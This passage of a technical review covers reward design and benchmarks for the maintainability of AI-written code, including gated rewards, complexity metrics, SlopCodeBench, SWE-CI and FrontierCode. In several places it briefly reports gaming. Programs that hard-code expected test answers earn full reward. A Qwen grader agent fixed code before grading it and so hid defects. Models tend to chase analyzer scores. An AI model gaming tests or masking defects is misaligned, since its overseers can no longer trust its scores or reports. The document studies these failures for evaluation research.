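If the model starts tidying code more ambitiously, and this raises quality to 0.65 but lowers the pass rate to 55%, the average reward rises to 0.54. So a gate doesn't guarantee that the pass rate won't fall. A smaller weight on quality reduces the incentive to trade a lower pass rate for higher quality.

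A developer might constrain the pass rate directly, asking for the highest possible quality as long as at least 60% of attempts pass. A common training method uses the reward $q + \lambda c$, where $q$ is quality and $c$ is correctness, and raises $\lambda$ when the pass rate falls below 60% and lowers it when the rate is above 60%. The reward at any moment is still a weighted sum, so a clean program that fails the tests may receive a higher reward than a flawed one that passes. The constraint applies only to the average pass rate. A model that could have reached 70% can also give up ten percentage points of correctness for higher quality.

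Constraints can also apply to quality. If a program must both pass the tests and get a clean report, the model can't make up for a security hole with good variable names. The blocking criteria in the FrontierCode benchmark work similarly. But if any finding fails a program, a false alarm about a missing comment is penalized as much as a crash. It seems more sensible to fail programs only for serious issues and score the rest.

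A gate also depends on the tests being right. If they reject a valid solution, it gets no credit for its quality. If they accept a clean program that merely hard-codes the expected answers, that program earns the full 1.00, more than a genuine solution with a medium issue. Kadam similarly argues that a correctness term doesn't prevent degenerate code, because a program written only for the test cases can pass and still be impossible to maintain.

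### Tiny differences when every attempt passes

Gated rewards are especially prone to the problem that led Cursor to stop dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO, because when every attempt in a group passes, only the quality score can vary.

Suppose all eight attempts pass the tests, four with a quality score of 0.60 and four with 0.61. With Robeyns and Aitchison's weights, they earn rewards of 0.800 and 0.805. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four attempts had failed and four had passed.

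If the developer only subtracts the mean, as in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the advantages shrink to ±0.0025. In a group where four attempts fail and four pass with a quality of 0.60, the advantages are ±0.30, or 120 times as large.

Two other papers support this remedy for scores on a continuous scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that after division by the standard deviation, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Training improved faster and reached higher rewards without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus random noise. When the true values are close together, dividing by the standard deviation mostly amplifies the noise, but it makes little difference for reliable pass-or-fail rewards.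 The amplified noise matters most when a language model judges quality, because it may score the same program 0.60 once and 0.61 the next time.

Dropping the division doesn't always help. When Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it while training a small model to call software tools, results were no better overall, and the model failed to learn the required format. Their own method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them up. This keeps more of the distinctions between rewards, but by its formula, quality scores of 0.60 and 0.61 would still become −1 and +1. The problem would also affect groups with both passes and failures, where the gap in quality would count as much as the gap in correctness unless the developer gave it a smaller weight.

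Dropping the division also makes the shape of the quality score matter more. With $q = 1/(1+W)$, going from 20 low-severity issues to 19 raises the reward by only about 0.001, so the model would learn almost nothing from fixing issues one at a time in a messy program. A score that falls more gradually as $W$ grows would work better.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters and mostly wrote short programs. Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation includes a test on two larger models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with 31 and 25 billion parameters. Kadam trained them with GRPO, using a reward that required a program to pass the tests and have no analyzer findings. For the results in the table, each model made four attempts at every task, and a selection script picked the best one using the example tests and the analyzers.

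| Measure | 31B, original | 31B, trained | 26B, original | 26B, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Programs with a security issue | 35.6% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Complexity per function | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Quality rating by a language model (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Correct on HumanEval+ | 94.0% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
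| Correct on recent contest problems | 29.1% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.8% |
| Correct on tasks in whole codebases | 15.5% | 13.7% | 10.2% | 10.3% |

Training led to a large, clear drop in the number of issues, but the tool that counted them included reports from the same analyzers Kadam used to pick the best attempts. The more independent measures changed little. Differences in complexity were within the margin of error, and only the 26B model got a clearly better rating from the language model. Human raters scored the trained models' programs 0.07 points higher on the five-point scale, which is within the margin of error of 0.26. Whether analyzer scores track reviewers' opinions at all is a separate question.

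This is much less encouraging than the 78.6% preference for Qwen's programs. But the comparison was harder, because Kadam's original models also had four attempts and an analyzer to choose the best one, while Robeyns and Aitchison compared two trained models. Larger models may also write code that needs less tidying.

The effect on correctness was mixed. On HumanEval+, an older set of short exercises, the 31B model lost almost six points and the 26B model gained more than six. Neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error on the contest problems or the whole-codebase tasks. Kadam suspects that the models had seen HumanEval+ in training, so the newer tasks are better evidence, and neither model showed signs of a large loss on them. Kadam didn't train any version on tests alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the quality requirement from that of the rest of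 the training.

Longer tasks also change what the score has to measure. If an agent edits a codebase whose existing issues add up to $W = 500$, adding a medium-severity issue lowers $1/(1+W)$ by only about 0.00001, so an analyzer would have to count only the issues the agent introduced. Even then, it could easily miss the problem METR found in the emoji function, where the agent ignored a helper that existed elsewhere in the project.

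Cursor has used style rewards on a far larger scale. It built Composer 2 from a model with 1.04 trillion parameters and trained it with reinforcement learning on long tasks that resembled real sessions in the Cursor editor. The reward covered correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with extra terms for coding style, communication and careless use of tools. Cursor adjusted these terms during training, so the results don't show how much the style reward contributed.

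Cursor's experience shows how hard it is to choose the quality terms in advance. During training, its model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times ignored every tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and sometimes added new rewards to correct them. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this upkeep is unavoidable, because no fixed reward stays effective as the model gets better at satisfying it.

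## Measuring maintainability by machine

An analyzer's score is easy to add to a reward, but it may be a poor measure of how maintainable the code is. Researchers have tried to measure maintainability both by calculating properties of the finished code and by having agents change it later.

### What the metrics calculate

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. In ordinary code, this is the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops, plus 1. A decision adds 1 whether it stands alone or sits inside three loops. Cognitive complexity, which the company now called Sonar introduced in 2017, accounts for nesting. Each break in the top-to-bottom flow adds 1, plus another 1 for every level of nesting around it.

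The maintainability index combines cyclomatic complexity $C$ with the number of lines $L$ and the Halstead volume $V$, a measure of size. If a function contains $N$ symbols and names in total, $n$ of them different, then $V = N \log_2 n$. A common version of the index runs from 0 to 100, with higher values for more maintainable code:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{100}{171}\,(171 - 5.2 \ln V - 0.23\,C - 16.2 \ln L)\right)$$

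The table applies all three metrics to functions for removing duplicate customer numbers.

| Version | Gives the right result | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | Maintainability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-line dictionary | Yes | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| Nested loops | Yes | 5 | 8 | 61 |
| Set | No, loses the order | 1 | 0 | 83 |

The nested version has two loops and two `if` statements, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4 + 1 = 5. For cognitive complexity, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2, the `if` inside the inner loop 3 and the last `if` 2, for a total of 8. The function has 10 lines and 48 symbols and names, 20 of them different, which gives a volume of about 207 and an index of 61. Tools count symbols differently, so their figures may differ from these by several points.

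All three metrics rank the dictionary version above the nested loops, as a reviewer would. But of the 21 points separating the two versions on the maintainability index, about 15 come from the number of lines, 5 from the volume and less than 1 from the complexity. The broken set version has the highest index because it is slightly shorter than the dictionary version. Renaming `items` to `q7` throughout would not change any figure in the table.

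Research on larger collections of code gives similar reasons for caution. Kadam cites an analysis of about 24,000 ratings in which cognitive complexity correlated with how long people took to understand code and how hard they found it, but not consistently with whether they understood it correctly. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI functions, complexity metrics added little information beyond function size. In another study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed an analyzer's checks.

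### Better techniques or just more attempts

Many published techniques are meant to produce cleaner code by calling the model several times, for example to criticize and rewrite its own work. Comparing them with a single plain attempt is unfair, because a developer could use the same number of calls to generate several plain attempts and pick the best one. In the October 2026 re-evaluation, Kadam therefore compared techniques with the same number of model calls per task (1, 4, 8 or 16).

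The baseline was best-of-n sampling, in which a script uses the example tests and the analyzers to pick the best of n separate attempts. One technique compared with it was an analyzer loop, in which the model writes a program and then gets up to three analyzer findings at a time to fix. The loop keeps a revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer findings.

The table shows maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and a judge's 1-to-5 rating of readability and maintainability. Best-of-n and the loop had four calls per task.

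| Model | Issues, one attempt | Issues, best of four | Issues, analyzer loop | Rating, one attempt | Rating, best of four | Rating, analyzer loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

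On every model, the loop left about half as many issues as best-of-n, but the judge rated the loop's programs lower. Cognitive complexity hardly changed. The judge rated the loop's programs higher than single attempts on three models and lower on the fourth.

The judge was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a practitioner. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated the loop clearly below best-of-n on three of the four models. Kadam and an engineer from the same company also rated a sample of the programs, without knowing which technique had produced each one. Their average rating for the loop was 0.14 points lower than for best-of-n, within the margin of error of 0.26. These human ratings can't show whether the loop makes code worse, but they make a large improvement unlikely.

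The result is surprising, because across the whole sample Kadam's ratings closely tracked the number of analyzer findings (a rank correlation of −0.81). A likely explanation is that programs with many findings usually have deeper problems too, and the loop removes only the findings. The number of findings can therefore be a fair guide to code quality until someone optimizes for it, which is a risk when analyzer scores are used as a training reward.

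Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. By simple averages, 51 of them beat a single attempt on what they were meant to improve. But only one beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error, and 22 did clearly worse. With so many comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins.

For techniques aimed at readability and maintainability, however, best-of-n had an advantage. These techniques were judged mainly by their score from Pylint, a Python style checker, and the best-of-n script also used Pylint's findings to choose among programs. For these techniques, the comparison therefore mostly shows that choosing among several attempts is a good way to raise a checker's score.

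### What practitioners want and what prompts deliver

For *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) held two workshops with 15 participants from seven organizations, including three of the researchers themselves. The practitioners put maintainability and readability first, and worried that generated code would add to technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later. They said maintainability was hard to measure and mattered most in large codebases, some with parts 10 to 15 years old. Yet only 17% of the 109 papers that Sun and colleagues reviewed examined maintainability, while about a third examined security.

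The team then tested whether a developer could get better code by asking for it. They used 17 issues that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Claude Sonnet 4 had all resolved in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. They gave each model back its own working patch and asked it to improve one quality without breaking anything. For maintainability and security, the request included findings from the static analyzer CodeQL.

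Many of the new patches no longer worked. With the maintainability prompt, GPT-4o resolved 9 of the 17 issues and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 16. With the security prompt, GPT-4o resolved 2 and Claude resolved 14. DeepSeek-Reasoner's results were between the two with both prompts. The quality of the working patches often didn't improve either. Among Claude's 16 working patches from the maintainability prompt, the number of maintainability findings fell in one, rose in two and stayed the same in 13.

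It's unclear how much of the lost correctness came from asking for quality. The models had to write each new patch in one step and in a strict format, and many patches failed because they didn't match the surrounding code. No control run used a neutral request to rewrite the patch.

The experiment also shows that the total number of findings can mislead. Each model's original 17 patches triggered more than 400 maintainability findings, compared with 30 for the human patches. But over 90% of each model's findings came from one patch, to the data library xarray, mostly because of circular imports, in which files depend on each other. Each model's other 16 patches had about 30 to 40 findings in total, hardly more than the human patches.

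### Making agents extend their own programs

Maintainability is about future changes, so a more direct test is to make some changes and evaluate the results. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly. The benchmark has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total.

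One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool must find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rework that code at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

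At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with the files it left behind and a description of the new behavior, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The description doesn't specify the internal structure, so the agent has to design it. Hidden tests then check the new behavior, and the tests from all earlier checkpoints run again to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

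Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function $f$ has a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity $C$ and its number of lines $L$:

$$\mathrm{mass}(f) = C(f) \times \sqrt{L(f)}$$

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Each small function has a mass of 3 × √16 = 12, so together they have a mass of 120. Erosion is then 200 / 320, or about 0.63.

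Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code in the program. The project's web page, *slop code bench*, uses "slop" to mean such surface patterns, not as a judgment of the code's overall quality.

None of the 15 models completed a problem without failing any tests. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests of new behavior at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at about half of those it failed tests carried over from earlier checkpoints.

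Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had written a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options, when one shared helper would have been enough.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as it did per commit in the projects. This difference in growth is hard to interpret, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit may change a single line.

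Erosion barely predicts how the next change will go, which is a problem for a measure of maintainability. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018. The number of lines in the program was a better predictor of both the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.212) and its cost (0.502, compared with 0.167 for erosion). These correlations give little support to the idea that erosion holds back progress, which the project's web page says happened in preliminary experiments. Erosion may still matter to human readers, or after many more than eight rounds of changes.

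Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed wasteful patterns to avoid. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the model passed every test at only 18 checkpoints instead of 29. GPT-5.3 Codex's code also became less eroded, with no change in its strict pass rate. With this prompt, the code usually started cleaner but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

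More capable models tend to write less eroded code. Across thirteen models current in October 2026, Kadam found a correlation of −0.97 between the share of long repository tasks a model solved and the erosion of its code on SlopCodeBench. But newer versions of a model don't always write less eroded code. In the runs by Orlanski and colleagues, average erosion rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

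### Replaying a project's history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has agents continue code that people wrote. It uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects, with the later version coming an average of 233 days and 71 commits after the earlier one. The agents start from the earlier version and try to make it pass the later version's tests.

In each round, an architect agent studies the failing tests and the code, then writes at most five requirements in plain language. A programmer agent edits the code to meet them, without running any tests. The benchmark then runs the tests, and the next round starts from the edited code. There are up to 20 rounds, and the same model normally fills both roles.

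The score compares the number of tests that pass now, $n$, with the number that passed at the start, $n_0$, and the number that the human project eventually passed, $n_*$:

$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n - n_0}{n_* - n_0} & \text{if } n \ge n_0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{n - n_0}{n_0} & \text{if } n < n_0 \end{cases}$$

So $a$ is 1 when the agents have closed the whole gap and −1 when they have broken every test that used to pass. EvoScore, the benchmark's overall measure, is an average over all $N$ rounds in which later rounds can count for more:

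$$\mathrm{EvoScore} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma^i}$$

Suppose the project passes 100 tests at the start and should eventually pass 150. The agents reach 120 after the first round, fall to 90 after the second and reach 150 after the third. The scores are 0.4, −0.1 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, every round counts equally and EvoScore is 0.43. With $\gamma = 2$, each round counts twice as much as the one before, and EvoScore rises to 0.60.

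Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and found that newer ones scored higher than older ones from the same company. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression (breaking a test that had passed before), and only two Claude Opus models managed this on more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, though they often affected fewer tests.

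An agent can get a low EvoScore even if its earlier code was easy to change. The agents tend to solve the easier requirements first, so progress would slow even in a clean codebase. A weaker model will also struggle with code that a stronger one could extend easily. To isolate maintainability, an experimenter would need to have the same agent make the same change to code that different models had written.

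### Tidy lines, short patches and duplicated code

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human version on the tasks that the agents solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the humans on the Pylint score, which reflects conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index. Chen and colleagues conclude that models write code that looks tidy but is more complex underneath.

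The split shows that a good style score does not guarantee a good maintainability index. The split is weaker evidence about complexity, because the index depends heavily on length. Human developers may have scored better partly because they moved code into smaller files.

The agents also changed fewer lines than the humans on these tasks. This is compatible with the finding that agents write verbose code, because SWE-CI counts the lines a patch changes, while SlopCodeBench measures the share of a whole program that is redundant. A patch that copies an existing ten-line block and alters one word is short, but nearly all of it is duplication. Such copying accounts for most of the growth in verbosity on SlopCodeBench, where the duplicated share nearly doubled over the course of a problem while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

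The instructions and the human baselines differed as well. The prompt for SWE-CI's programmer agent asks for necessary changes only, while the standard SlopCodeBench prompt just asks for a program that fully meets the specification. SWE-CI's human patches cover months of work, some of it probably unrelated to the tests. Many of the extra human lines could belong to other features, though Chen and colleagues see them as an investment in better structure.

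AI patches for single bugs can be shorter or longer than human patches. On the 17 issues that Sun and colleagues studied, human patches added an average of 2.7 lines, compared with 2.4 for DeepSeek-Reasoner, 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16.7 for GPT-4o.

### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when developers review and correct an agent's work over months, which benchmarks can't show. The study covered 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, the AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of Cursor's configuration files and matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files.

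The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If warnings doubled in adopting projects while rising by half in similar projects, the estimated effect of adoption would be an increase of a third (2 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33). This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed parallel trends without adoption. Before adoption, the trends in the two groups did not differ significantly.

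| Measure | Average change after adoption | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | +2.6% | 4.4 points |
| Lines added | +28.6% | 13.7 points |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | 6.7 points |
| Duplicated share of lines | +7.0% | 4.8 points |
| Total cognitive complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 points |

The changes in commits and duplication were not statistically significant. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this effect disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted. The comparison adjusts for the number of lines, so project growth alone shouldn't explain them.

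In a second analysis, He and colleagues found that projects added fewer lines in the months after their warnings and complexity rose. This is some evidence that static measures predict how easily a project can change, which SlopCodeBench did not find for erosion. But lines added are a poor measure of progress, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add hardly any.

The configuration files show only that someone tried Cursor, not how much of the code it wrote. Projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools. The data also end in August 2025, so they mostly describe much weaker models than those of late 2026.

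### Later changes as a training reward

Orlanski et al. and Chen et al. used later changes only to evaluate models. A training system could also reward the outcome of later changes, most simply by treating a whole chain of checkpoints as one rollout and rewarding the final result. But GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a bad design at the first checkpoint would get the same credit as a skillful repair at the fourth. The model would need a very large number of chains to learn the difference.

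A more precise method would score only the first version of the program. The system would collect several versions, then have one fixed agent attempt the same later change $K$ times on each of them. The reward for version $i$ could be

$$r_i = c_i \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_{ik}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the version passes its own tests and 0 if it doesn't, $m_{ik}$ is 1 if attempt $k$ at the later change passes, and $\beta$ is the weight given to later changes. A version that fails its own tests gets no credit for later changes.

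This method takes much more computation, because eight versions with four later attempts on each require 40 agent sessions instead of 8. At GPT-5.5's average cost on SlopCodeBench, $1.51 per checkpoint, that is about $60 per task instead of $12. A company training its own model would pay less than these public prices, but it would still need five times as many sessions.

The rewards would also be noisy. Suppose the later change succeeds 60% of the time on a well-structured version and 50% of the time on a messy one. With four attempts on each, the messy version would have more successes about a quarter of the time, and the two would tie about another quarter of the time. The model could still learn to prefer the better structure, but it would need many more examples than with a reliable reward.

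The reward would also arrive late. GPT-5.5 took an average of 6 minutes per checkpoint, so following a program through five more checkpoints would take about half an hour. The training system would have to either wait or update the model in the meantime, in which case the reward would be for code written by an older version.

Suitable tasks are also scarce. Chen and colleagues began with 4,923 projects and 8,311 pairs of versions, but only 137 pairs passed their automatic checks. Orlanski and colleagues wrote their 36 problems by hand. SWE-Universe, by comparison, has more than 800,000 tasks with a single change each. A model trained on a small set of later changes could also learn to prepare for those particular changes by adding options and layers that nobody asked for. A maintainer would object to these additions as a problem of scope.

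Even a reliable version of this reward would measure how easily one particular agent can change the code. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and may have little trouble with duplication that would exhaust a person. As these agents improve, they will probably succeed at changing messy and clean code alike, and the reward will then stop favoring clean code.

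## Maintainers' standards written as a grading rubric

An experienced maintainer can often spot a program's weaknesses just by reading the code, without the a lot of computation needed to have agents extend it again and again. If maintainers write down what they look for, a grader can apply the same standard to every attempt. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark on this idea, partly in response to METR's finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

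### What FrontierCode checks

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June 2026. More than 20 developers wrote its 150 tasks, based on 36 open-source projects that they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some tasks combine several related pull requests and others are free-form requests, whereas each SWE-bench task comes from a single pull request.

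The agent gets a short description of the task, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the codebase, as a new human contributor would. The grading covers six qualities:

| Quality | How FrontierCode checks it | The patch passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioral correctness | Runs hidden tests, sometimes adapted to the patch | The tests pass |
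| Regression safety | Runs a command on the changed project | The command reports no error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Runs the project's build, formatting and style checks | The checks report no error |
| Test correctness | Runs the agent's own tests on the old code | The tests fail |
| Scope | Compares the change with limits set in advance | The change stays within them |
| Code quality | Has a language model read the patch with a written criterion | The model's score reaches a threshold |

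FrontierCode requires the agent's own tests to fail on the old code, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the bug. Suppose the task is to repair the version of the customer-number function that loses the order. A new test with the input `[1, 1, 2]` passes on the old code, so FrontierCode would reject it. A test with `[3, 1, 3, 2]` fails on the old code and meets the criterion. But the check is easy to satisfy when a task adds something new. Any test that calls a new function fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test checks nothing about the result.

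Scope limits can specify which files an agent may change or cap the number of changed lines. A language model can also check whether a change stays inside a particular function. These limits catch out-of-scope changes that tests of behavior rarely detect.

Adapting the tests to each patch keeps them from depending on function names that the task never stated. OpenAI found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, and it is still common in newer benchmarks. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found hidden names or file paths in the tests for 25 of the 98 tasks in the SWE-Milestone benchmark. Parts of the code with this problem failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it. FrontierCode uses mutagent, a tool in which a language model edits the tests to match the names and messages in the agent's solution. The edited tests then run as usual.

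Mutagent may also edit the agent's code, which is riskier because a model that is supposed to change only a name might also fix a bug. The Qwen Team had this problem with a different grader, an agent that evaluates whole programs. *The Verification Horizon* reports that this grader sometimes fixed the code before grading it, which hid real defects.

### How the score works

Each criterion is either a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would make the maintainer refuse the patch, such as a failed test, poor performance or an unrelated change. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style and readability that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

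$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker} \\[1ex] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here is an example with invented criteria and weights:

| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests pass | Yes | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| New tests fail on the old code | Yes | 1 | Pass | Pass |
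| Only the expected files change | Yes | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Names are clear | No | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Code follows the project's style | No | 1 | Fail | Pass |

Patch A meets criteria worth 8 of the 10 points and scores 0.80. Patch B meets criteria worth 9 points but fails a blocker, so it scores 0. If three of a model's five attempts look like A and two look like B, its pass rate is 60% and its average score is 48%.

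With these weights, every patch that meets the blocking criteria scores at least 0.80, so style and naming together can change the score by at most 0.20. The maintainer's most important decision is therefore which criteria to make blocking.

Blockers also mean that a single grading error can give a valid patch a score of zero. If a task has ten blockers and each wrongly rejects 2% of valid patches, independently of the others, about 18% of valid patches score zero ($1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$).

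### Two patches that behave the same

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to add a helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that puts `warning:` in front of a message and always prints it to standard error. It must then use the helper for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings have several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the helper, as in this simplified example:

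```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place. But the maintainer made the first form a blocker, and the second scores zero.

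Lu and colleagues explain that the second version assumes the helper will always write to standard error. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The objection seems sound to me, since the helper is meant to control all warnings from one place and the better version takes no extra work.

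It is less clear whether the problem should block a merge. The task description requires warnings to go to standard error, so the agent's assumption is true for now. A human contributor could fix the problem in minutes after a review comment, but the scoring rule gives the patch no more credit than one that doesn't compile.

If every rollout in a GRPO group made this mistake, neither the rule nor a non-blocker with a large weight could teach the model the better form, because the reward can favor that form only when at least one rollout uses it.

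A test could check the maintainer's concern by temporarily replacing the helper with one that writes to a file, triggering a warning, and checking that every line reaches the file. This is a small, low-effort version of judging code by a later change, and it works because the maintainer can name the change in advance.

### Attacking and calibrating a rubric

Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author has to test the rubric in two ways. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat.

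Next, the author writes four solutions of differing quality, aiming for scores spread between 0 and 100%, to test whether the rubric can separate mediocre from good work. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task, and researchers solve a random selection of tasks themselves to check that the instructions and grading are fair.

These checks are sensible for a benchmark, but a training run would be a much harder test of them, because a model may make many thousands of attempts and every successful trick earns a reward. The Qwen Team, for instance, had to keep updating the monitor it used to detect shortcuts.

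The process also doesn't establish that other maintainers would agree with the rubric. Lu and colleagues write that any patch meeting the criteria would win approval, but they report no experiment in which maintainers reviewed high- and low-scoring patches without knowing the scores. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches their own projects had already merged, so one author's blockers may well include objections a colleague would waive.

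### Cognition's stake in the results

Cognition sells coding agents and trains coding models, so it has an interest in how its benchmark ranks them. It also keeps the tasks private, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers but prevents outsiders from inspecting the rubrics. OpenAI could find the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified only because it had access to them.

Cognition's claim about accuracy is hard to assess for the same reason. Lu and colleagues describe it both as an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro and as 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, which would also include false negatives. An 81% reduction could mean a drop from 20% to 3.8% or from 5% to about 1%. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI's reviewers marked about a third of its public tasks as broken.

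In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. A company could provide much of this without publishing every task, for example by letting an independent group audit a sample.

Some evidence suggests that Cognition hasn't tuned its own model to FrontierCode. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model that Cognition made by training Kimi K3, an existing model, with more reinforcement learning. This training raised the score from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 and from 17.7% to 23.9% on the harder version 2.0, gains of 5.8 and 6.2 points. If the training had mainly taught SWE-2 the quirks of version 1.1, the gain should have been smaller on 2.0, unless the two versions share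 many tasks.

### Scores at launch and since

The first version reported results for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4% respectively. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8%.

Because each set contains the next, these figures also give rough scores for the easier tasks. Opus 4.8 scored about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and about 55% on the middle 50, while Kimi K2.6 scored about 79% and 28%. The low headline figure of 13.4% comes from a set chosen for its difficulty, and Opus 4.8 already met the maintainers' standards on most of the easier tasks.

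Version 1.1 added a rule against looking up answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent may use the internet, but a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting a source that contains the solution.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The scores below are for each model's best reasoning setting.

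| Model | Version 1.1 | Drop in points | Version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
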